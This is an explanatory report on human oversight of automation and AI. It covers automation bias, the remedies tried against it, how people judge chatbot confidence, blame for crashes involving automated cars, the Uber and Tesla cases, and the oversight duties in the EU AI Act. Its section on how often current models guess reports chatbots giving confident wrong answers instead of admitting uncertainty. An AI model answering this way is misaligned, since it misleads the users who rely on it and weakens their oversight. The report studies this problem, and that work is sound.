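Bansal and colleagues also tried giving people arguments for two possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on uncertain cases, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve. People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its value. On beer reviews, 70 percent of those who saw expert-written explanations of this kind found the AI helpful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence, yet the two groups were about equally accurate.

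More information about a model can make its errors harder to find. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who could see more of a model's inner workings were worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, possibly because they had too much to take in.

These experiments used older and simpler AI, but a later experiment with a language model supports their findings. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources and contradictions give readers something to check, unlike a smooth argument for a wrong answer.

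### Making people think before they see the advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think for themselves. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or make their own choice first, which they could then revise.

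When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion chose the ingredient it named 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent in the other three arrangements. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient. The middle row is calculated from the other two, based on the AI being wrong in a quarter of cases.

| | Suggestion shown immediately | Made to think first | No AI |
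|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| AI right (calculated) | about 72% | about 67% | about 40% |
| All meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Making people think first more than tripled their success when the AI was wrong, but their overall score hardly changed. They apparently benefited less from the AI when it was right, though rounding and statistical adjustments make the exact loss uncertain. Wrong advice still did harm, since people without any AI did much better on the meals the AI got wrong.

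The three arrangements did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than waiting. It had 199 participants, and each saw only three wrong suggestions per arrangement, which is too few to detect a modest difference. Showing a confidence warning with the immediate suggestion made no significant difference either.

### Showing people failures in training

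In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to supervise a simulated process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. With so few participants, the study is weak evidence on whether the extra checking stops people from accepting a wrong diagnosis. In later work by Manzey and colleagues, some participants accepted a wrong diagnosis even after opening the reading that contradicted it.

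People seem to remember failures more than successes. In the later study, Manzey and colleagues found that experiencing an aid's failure affected people's behaviour more than experiencing its success. This makes failure training effective against complacency, but it could also lead people to reject a good system, as participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study did after watching a model make mistakes.

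A trainer can reduce this risk by telling people how rare failures are. If five of 20 training cases contain an error, trainees may expect the machine to fail a quarter of the time, even if it fails only once in 1,000 cases. The failures in training also need to resemble those that occur at work. For example, practice at rejecting wrong instructions does little to prepare someone to notice that an alarm has not sounded. Skitka and colleagues' training had the same limitation.

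### Why fluent chatbots are hard to judge

A chatbot can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one, so the wording can mislead users, who often have little else to judge the answer by.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied 301 Americans, who each read a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which is the probability it assigns to an answer and which users normally don't see.

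Steyvers calls the difference between what models know and what people think models know the "calibration gap" (UC Irvine, 2025). There is also a discrimination gap, which means that people are worse than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The model's internal confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75 to 78 percent of the time. People who had read the model's standard explanations rated the right answer higher only about 59 or 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent.

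Longer explanations (typically 115 words rather than 34 for one model) made people more confident in an answer without making them better at recognising errors. People did adjust their trust to the confidence expressed, trusting "I am not sure" least, "I am somewhat sure" more, and "I am sure" most.

Steyvers and colleagues therefore estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They analysed only the answers that participants had happened to see with suitable wording, rather than building a chatbot that worked this way. Both gaps narrowed, but people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Recognising a doubtful answer would have helped them little, because they rarely knew better than the model. When they changed its answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those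 questions.

These gaps may be a different size for today's chatbots. The models tested are now several generations old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. Accuracy on the chosen questions was only 50 to 63 percent, so people may have been overconfident in the models partly because they expected more typical questions.

Expressions of doubt can improve decisions in other circumstances. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and gave more accurate answers, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal doubt, as in "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

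Better motivation does not seem to be enough to stop people from over-relying on faulty AI. In one of Shaw and Nave's 2026 experiments on reasoning puzzles, participants were paid for correct answers and got feedback after each puzzle, but a faulty chatbot still made them less accurate.

### How often current models guess

A chatbot can warn users about a doubtful answer only if it replies "I don't know," and leading models differ greatly in how often they do. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, introduced a test of this in *AA-Omniscience*. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business.

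The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of a model's responses, excluding correct ones, that are wrong answers rather than partial answers or admissions that it does not know. The figures below are from autumn 2026. Those for the GPT models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), those for Claude and for Carbon at high effort from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the two lowest rates from its leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

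| Model | Maker | Effort | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

Suppose two chatbots each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the remaining 300, the first guesses wrong on 59 percent and the second on 4 percent, and both respond "I don't know" to the rest. The first is wrong on 177 of the 877 questions it attempts, or about 20 percent, and the second on 12 of 712, or less than 2 percent. Someone who learned to trust the second chatbot's answers would be badly overconfident after switching to the first, even though both answer the same number of questions correctly.

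A model can have a low rate without answering many questions correctly. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates at 8 percent. A model that answers most questions correctly can also have a high rate. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall score on the leaderboard and answers 79 percent of all the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, is 67, so it gets about 12 percent of all the questions wrong. That implies a rate of roughly 57 percent, close to the highest in the table.

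The rates also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that OpenAI's rate at maximum effort fell from 92 to 51 percent with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The firm removed the easiest questions from the test in October, so the later 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra may not mean that the model guesses more. What a user learned about a chatbot in the summer may be wrong by winter. The test measures recall of facts, so the rates may not apply when a chatbot reasons through a problem or looks up the answer.

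### What the remedies cost

The most obvious drawback is time. A 30-second wait before each suggestion adds 50 minutes to a day with 100 decisions. Checking sources or extra readings can take even longer, and people in a hurry may skip it.

People may also dislike the remedies that help them most. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the AI as more complex when they had to think first (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also liked it slightly less, though that difference could be due to chance. Across the experiment, people who trusted and liked the AI more did worse when it was wrong. An employer who chooses the system its staff prefer may therefore choose one with which staff miss more errors.

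The benefits may also be uneven. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement ingredient, having to think first clearly helped only people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, their success rate rose from 2 to 11 percent, while everyone else's rose from 3 to 6 percent. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the easier part, identifying the ingredient to remove.

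As a system improves, making people think first causes them to miss more good advice. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them wrong, and people respond as they did in the meal experiment. Making them think first would lead to about 10 more right decisions on the 50 wrong suggestions and about 48 fewer on the 950 correct ones. That would be worthwhile only if following a wrong suggestion did at least about five times as much harm as missing a correct one. The loss may be smaller, because people might learn to accept advice from such a reliable system.

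Applying a remedy only to doubtful cases would reduce all of these drawbacks. If the 30-second wait applied only to the 10% of cases where the system was least confident, it would take 5 minutes a day instead of 50. But, as when people review only the uncertain cases, this would still miss errors the system makes with high confidence.

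## Whom do people blame when a supervised machine fails?

When a human and a machine share control and both make a mistake, people tend to blame the human more, though the difference was small in a nationally representative sample. When only one of them is driving, people often blame a machine more than they would blame a human for the same mistake. Expecting to be blamed also affects how people use machines and can make their work worse. There is little direct evidence on whether people want a human supervisor so that someone is answerable.

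### When the human and the machine both err

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked Americans about imaginary crashes involving cars with two drivers. The main driver drives, while the second watches and should step in if the main driver makes a mistake. In some crashes a machine supervised a human, and in others a human supervised a machine, as with Tesla's Autopilot.

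A pedestrian dies in every story. In one version, the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver swerves into the pedestrian, so only the second driver errs. In the other, the main driver heads towards the pedestrian and the second driver fails to swerve, so both err. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much blame each driver deserved and, in most of the studies, how much each had caused the death.

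When only the second driver erred, people blamed that driver far more than the first, whether the second driver was the human or the machine. When both drivers erred, people blamed the human more. The table shows how many more points the human received than the machine.

| Study | Participants | Material | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 786 online workers | Short stories | 16.9 |
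| Second | 382 online workers | Short stories | 17.5 |
| Third | 389 online workers | Stories in which someone dies either way | 3.6 |
| Fourth | 375 online workers | Imitation news articles | 10.7 |
| Fifth | 2,000 people representative of the US | The same news articles | 2.6 |

The gap arises partly because people blame a machine less when a human is involved. In the second study, a machine that drove alone and hit the pedestrian received 76 points of blame. A machine that made the same mistake under a human supervisor received 60, and one that failed to correct a human driver received 49.

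Awad and colleagues warn that juries may therefore let carmakers off too lightly. The first two studies support this concern, but the fifth supports it much less. Its average ratings work out at about 69 for the human and 67 for the machine, so people blamed both heavily. The fourth and fifth studies used the same articles, which suggests that the size of the gap depends on who takes part. The last two studies included no car that drove itself without a human, so they cannot show whether a human's presence reduced the blame on the machine.

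### When people blame the machine more

Other experiments have found the opposite pattern. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, gave 515 people stories about a driver who made a mistake and crashed. The driver was a human for some participants and a machine for others, and the two never shared control. Overall, people blamed the machine more than the human for the same mistakes.

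Participants also considered how difficult the situation was. In the second study, drivers received an average of about 73 points out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. High expectations do not easily explain the extra blame for machines, because participants thought a machine was slightly more likely than a human to make such mistakes. However, they said this after reading several stories about crashes, which may have lowered their expectations.

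According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, Peng Liu and colleagues had participants read about a crash in a car whose driver supervised the automation. Either the automation or the driver caused the crash. Participants blamed the automation and its maker more when the automation was at fault than they blamed the driver when the driver was at fault. They also judged the crash caused by the automation to be more severe and thought its victim deserved more compensation, even when the injuries were the same.

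The designs explain much of the disagreement:

| Study | Who controlled the car | Who erred | Who received more blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | Human and machine | Both | Human |
| Franklin and colleagues | Human or machine alone | The only driver | Machine |
| Liu and colleagues | Human and machine | One of them | Machine |

Awad and colleagues asked how people divide blame within one crash, while the other two studies compared separate crashes that each had one culprit. Someone could consistently give both kinds of answer by holding machines to a higher standard when they drive alone but expecting a human who shares control to prevent the machine's mistakes. Edmond Awad worked on the first two papers, so the difference is unlikely to come from how one research group runs its studies.

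The designs do not fully explain the results, because some of Awad and colleagues' stories also had a single culprit in a shared car, and they found no reliable difference between humans and machines in those cases.

People may blame humans and machines in the same way when neither supervises the other. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people on driving, medical and military decisions in which a human and a machine acted independently. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a rule or norm, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. The extra blame people place on the human in shared cars may therefore depend on their seeing the human as in charge of the machine.

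People may split credit between a human and an AI more evenly than they split blame. In an experiment on drivers with an AI assistant, *Intelligence brings responsibility* found that people held the driver much more responsible than the active assistant for a crash, but held the two about equally responsible when there was no crash.

When the human has no control at all, people mostly blame others. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people assigned little blame to the users of fully autonomous cars and a lot to manufacturers and the government. However, *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) describes earlier research in which people held occupants partly responsible because the occupants should have foreseen that the car might cause harm.

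### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a human operator can take the blame for a machine's failure that they had limited power to prevent. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because the blame damages the operator's reputation and leaves the technology's intact.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, so the autopilot could not work and the pilots had to take over. The computer also no longer prevented them from making dangerous manoeuvres. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the wings lost lift.

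The plane's design made recovery harder. When the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected the sensor reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The two pilots were also moving their control sticks in opposite directions, and neither could feel what the other was doing. The plane hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze.

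French investigators attributed the crash to a combination of causes, including the feedback from the aircraft's systems, the crew's training and the crew's response. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. One CNN report didn't mention until its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Elish also criticises the rules for certifying autopilots, which treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Under these rules, if the plane then crashes, only the pilot can be considered to have failed.

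Elish claims that blame tends to fall on the nearest operator. Her case studies show that this can happen, but not how often. She also gives a counterexample. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press and plaintiffs blamed the computer and its manufacturer instead of the technicians. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no way to see the fault, and because investigators had already spent months looking into the causes when the accidents became public.

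Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested the descriptive claim with 250 people. In each story, a car drives itself for a long time, then suddenly asks the driver to take over. The driver fails to, and the car crashes. Depending on the story, the driver had been paying full attention, choosing something on the entertainment system, or daydreaming.

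Participants understood that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash. But they did not blame drivers less for this, and they did not shift blame to the car or its maker. On a 100-point scale, the driver received an estimated 65 points more blame than the car and 56 more than the manufacturer. Distracted drivers received about 10 points more than attentive ones, so even an attentive driver took most of the blame. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether the length of the distraction affects blame, because the published description of the long daydream says it took only "a few seconds".

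The claim that people should blame the operator less depends on the principle that blame should match a person's ability to prevent the harm. Under this principle, it is still reasonable to blame a driver for deciding to read the news, because that choice makes them less able to respond, much as drinking does. It is harder to justify blaming a daydreaming driver just as much, as Beckers and colleagues' participants did, because people's minds wander easily when they have little to do.

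The Air France pilots are a mixed case. Their controls worked, and for part of the fall they had enough height to recover. Elish accepts that they had enough information to respond, but argues that the system left them badly placed to use it. Her argument is better support for the claim that the people who designed the controls, set the training and delayed the new sensors received too little attention than for the claim that the pilots did nothing wrong, and those people can be blamed more without blaming the pilots less.

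### Doctors who disagree with AI

A doctor can look more careless when an AI has spotted the problem the doctor missed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether the jurors knew how often the AI was wrong.

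In the brain case, the share of jurors who sided with the patient was:

| What jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors knew its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. A correct answer from the AI may have made the bleed seem easier to find, while a wrong one may have made it seem harder. This inference is partly reasonable, since a problem that software detects may also be easier for a doctor to see, but AI and doctors can be good at spotting different things.

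Jurors also see a misleading sample of a doctor's disagreements with AI. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, of which only 20 show a real bleed. A radiologist dismisses 78 of the 80 false alarms and 2 of the 20 real bleeds. The radiologist was right in 78 of these 80 disagreements, but only the 2 patients with missed bleeds have a reason to sue. Each jury therefore hears about a case in which the AI was right and the doctor was wrong.

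Telling jurors how often the AI errs can help them put such a case in context. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, suggests that people often assume AI is always right and become more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it once they learn that it makes mistakes. When the AI missed the bleed too, knowing the error rate may have helped for another reason. If the AI rarely misses a bleed, one that it missed was probably hard to see.

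How the doctor works with the AI also affects blame. In a follow-up experiment with the same kind of case, nearly 75 percent of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist read it twice (Radiology Business, *Medical malpractice and AI*). The second reading may have made the radiologist seem more diligent, even though it did not help the patient. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

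The same problem can arise when doctors choose a treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 Americans to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. American experiments suggest that jurors are more likely to hold a doctor liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation, according to Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Legal scholars had argued that doctors would face more liability for following unusual advice from an AI. Tacconelli and colleagues' own trial extended this research to legal systems in which court-appointed experts judge the doctor instead of a jury.

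All of these participants judged short written cases. A real jury hears from expert witnesses and discusses the evidence, which could make the AI's answer matter more or less.

### How expected blame changes behaviour

If doctors expect these reactions, they have a reason to follow an AI even when they think it is wrong. Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology experiments, told Radiology Business that radiologists risk too much by disagreeing with AI, because others will use the disagreement against them if they turn out to be wrong. A doctor who gives in to this pressure will no longer catch the AI's false alarms and may order needless tests. The experiments measured jurors' opinions, though, so they do not show how many doctors behave this way.

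Accountability can also make people more careful. In a follow-up to their 1999 flight experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Accountability for other parts of the job did not have the same benefit. This makes sense, because someone judged only on speed, for example, has little reason to stop and check the machine.

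People may also use a machine less if they worry about how using it makes them look. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 American freelancers to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "bicycle". They chose a category, saw an AI's suggestion, and could then keep their answer or switch. They knew the AI was right 85 percent of the time.

A personnel specialist would rate the workers, and those with higher ratings had a better chance of another job at double the pay. For a randomly chosen third of the workers, the specialist saw only how many final answers were right. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all the workers that the specialist would judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be if they did the task again with the AI.

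| | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Right before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Right in the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The difference in the middle row could easily be due to chance. Over 50 images, workers whose AI use was visible switched about two fewer times and made more than one extra mistake. They were no better at recognising bad suggestions, and Almog calculated that they would have done about as well by ignoring some of the AI's suggestions at random. No worker was more accurate than the AI before seeing its suggestions, so most of them needed to follow it more.

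The workers had reason for their fear. When Almog later asked some of them to rate other workers, each extra percentage point of AI use lowered their ratings by about a third as much as each extra point of accuracy raised them, even though the raters could earn more by favouring people who would be accurate. Some workers knew that the specialist had heard about their good record, but this made no detectable difference.

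Workers seemed especially worried about appearing to lack confidence in their judgment. Almog let them choose one strength to highlight in public feedback. When they expected the feedback to mention their use of AI, 26 percent chose confidence in their judgment, compared with 12 percent when it would not be mentioned.

Almog's experiment measured concern about reputation rather than blame for a particular error, which helps explain why the freelancers followed the AI less while doctors have a reason to follow it more. The specialist saw how often each freelancer had relied on the AI but not which suggestions were right, so relying on it often could look like weakness. A jury sees one case in which the AI was right and the doctor was wrong, so disagreeing with the AI can look careless. An employer could avoid both problems by judging people on a large sample of their decisions, including those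 in which they were right to overrule the machine.

### Do people want someone to answer for mistakes?

People may want a human supervisor to prevent mistakes, to answer for them afterwards, or both. Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes* claims that people intuitively want someone to take the blame for a crash, but does not test whether they want supervision for that reason.

The closest thing to a direct test is a weapons experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues. Telling people that officers would be accountable did not raise support for the autonomous drone, which is evidence against a strong demand for accountability. But a human commander ordered the attack in every version, so participants may have assumed that someone would answer for it anyway. The experiment could not show how people would react if nobody were accountable.

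People also seem able to find someone to blame when there is no supervisor. They heavily blamed the manufacturer and the government when a fully autonomous car crashed, and in Awad and colleagues' second study they blamed a car or its maker most when no human shared control. A company can pay compensation and change its software, which an individual supervisor usually cannot do. But it cannot feel guilt or go to prison, and some people may want that kind of punishment.

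Other evidence fits a wish to prevent accidents at least as well as a wish for someone to blame. PAVE's *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* describes research on crashes in which an autonomous car was not at fault. People noticed that the occupant had not been in control and imagined what might have happened if the occupant had been. The three-quarters of Americans who wanted manual control of a driverless car wanted it in case something went wrong, which suggests they hoped to avoid a crash.

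A better experiment would vary supervision and accountability separately. Researchers could describe the same machine to everyone, but tell half of the participants that its maker would pay for any harm and a named executive could be prosecuted, and the other half that nobody would be liable. Suppose 70 percent wanted a human supervisor when nobody was liable, but only 50 percent did when the maker and the executive were. Wanting someone to hold accountable would then account for 20 percentage points of the demand for supervision. If the share stayed at 70 percent, people would probably want the supervisor for other reasons, such as preventing the harm.

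## How do courts and laws divide responsibility between supervisor and maker?

In two American crashes that went to court, the person supervising the car received most of the legal blame, although the company had also made serious mistakes. Newer European and British laws put more duties on the companies that build and use automated systems. One way to judge these arrangements is by whether the person held responsible had the time, information and power to prevent the harm. A person who lacked any of these may be a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they could not have stopped.

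### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was in the driver's seat.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates such accidents. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car because her phone distracted her. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent nearly a third of it looking down towards the phone, including about five of the six seconds before the crash. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably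 enough to avoid Herzberg or at least slow the car.

The investigators also found that Uber had contributed to the crash. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it did not use her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also not programmed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported occasionally meeting such pedestrians.

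The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if braking could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Tests suggested that Volvo's system could have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

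That left the operator as the main safeguard, which Uber had also weakened. About five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators per car to one. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, which could have shown an operator using a phone. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and installed a system that sends an alert when the operator looks away for several seconds.

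Vasquez would have had the time, information and power to prevent the crash only if she had already been watching the road. She chose to stream a show, which is easier to blame her for than letting her mind wander. Uber had months to restore the second operator, review the recordings or turn Volvo's automatic braking back on, and it should have expected some operators to stop paying attention. The NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency and concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

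Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter soon after the crash, so no jury compared Uber's share of the fault with Vasquez's. The investigators did not compare them either, because their job is to find causes and recommend improvements, and federal law bars the use of their reports in lawsuits over damages.

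### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide fault by percentage, as one did after a crash in Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

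McGee could have prevented the crash. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He knew that stopping at signs was his job. He was also pressing the accelerator, and the car had displayed an alert about 66 seconds before the crash that its cruise control would not brake.

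But McGee also said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. The car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, yet it did not sound an alarm or use its emergency brakes. Tesla's manual restricted Autopilot's steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on two-lane country roads like this one.

Tesla also recorded McGee's own misuse of Autopilot. In the three months he owned the car, he received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, put the car in park and then back in drive, and continued with Autopilot on. He had already received one strikeout on the trip that ended in the crash. Tesla did not train him further or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

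In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, in the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These amounts are 33 percent of total losses of about $59 million and $70 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, so Tesla owed about $243 million in all. McGee had already settled with the victims.

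The victims' lawyers argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked automatically for hazards outside its lane. Tesla (2025) replied that no car at the time could have prevented the crash and that McGee alone had caused it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports Tesla's appeal, adds that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for hazards that aren't there and get hit from behind.

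These objections are fair against the third feature but weaker against the first. Tesla had already decided where drivers should use Autopilot and told them so in the manual. Enforcing that limit would have relied less on a warning that drivers may not read. It is still uncertain whether enforcement would have prevented this crash. The victims' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone and crashed even without Autopilot, and blocking the system would not have stopped him from accelerating.

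The Chamber also argues that the verdict discourages companies from adding safety features, since Tesla could have reduced its legal risk by selling the car without Autopilot. This is a real danger if courts hold makers responsible for every misuse, but less of a concern if makers are liable only for misuse that they know about and could cheaply prevent. It is harder to decide how far companies must go to make their products foolproof, which Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* calls an old question in product liability.

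### The appeal

In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. According to Insurance Journal, she wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending there.

Much of the dispute concerns punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, argues that Florida law rules them out when a company followed industry standards, tried to reduce the risks and was less at fault than someone else. The foundation relies on a 2025 Florida decision, *Tesla v. Banner*, that rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the whole judgment or at least limit the punitive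 damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The table shows what Tesla would owe under each outcome if the court upheld the compensation and the jury's division of fault.

| Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|
| $200 million, as the jury decided | $243 million |
| Three times the compensation | $170 million |
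| Equal to the compensation | $85 million |
| None | $43 million |

Even at the lowest total, the case would show that a maker can owe tens of millions of dollars for a crash that was mostly the driver's fault. But few such cases produce a ruling that other courts can follow, because companies often settle. In September 2026, Tesla settled another suit over a death involving Autopilot, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

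### The EU's AI Act

Courts usually divide responsibility after someone has been harmed, but the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, assigns duties in advance. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, loan or public benefit, or that perform a safety function in certain products.

Article 14 concerns the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

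- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the system's output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, tell the provider about risks, and suspend use if the system appears dangerous. For example, a software company that sells a loan-scoring system would have to design it so that staff can reject a score, and a bank that uses the system would have to give a trained loan officer the authority to do so.

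Companies do not yet have to meet these duties under the latest timetable. The Act was originally due to apply them from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and lending, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The two articles deal well with information and power but barely address the time needed for review. A loan officer who must review 200 applications in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. Even with excellent training and full authority to reject the system's scores, the officer may be unable to check them. A regulator could treat adequate time as part of the "support" that Article 26 requires, but the Act sets no minimum.

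The provision on automation bias is also weak if providers treat it as a duty to warn people. The experiments on supervisors showed that people can know a machine makes mistakes and still miss them. A provider could do more by making errors easier to see on the screen and testing whether overseers catch them.

The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate checks are better than having two people share one screen, where each may leave the job to the other.

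A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The penalty falls on the companies that set the workload and design the software. But the fines go to the state, so an injured person has to seek compensation under other laws.

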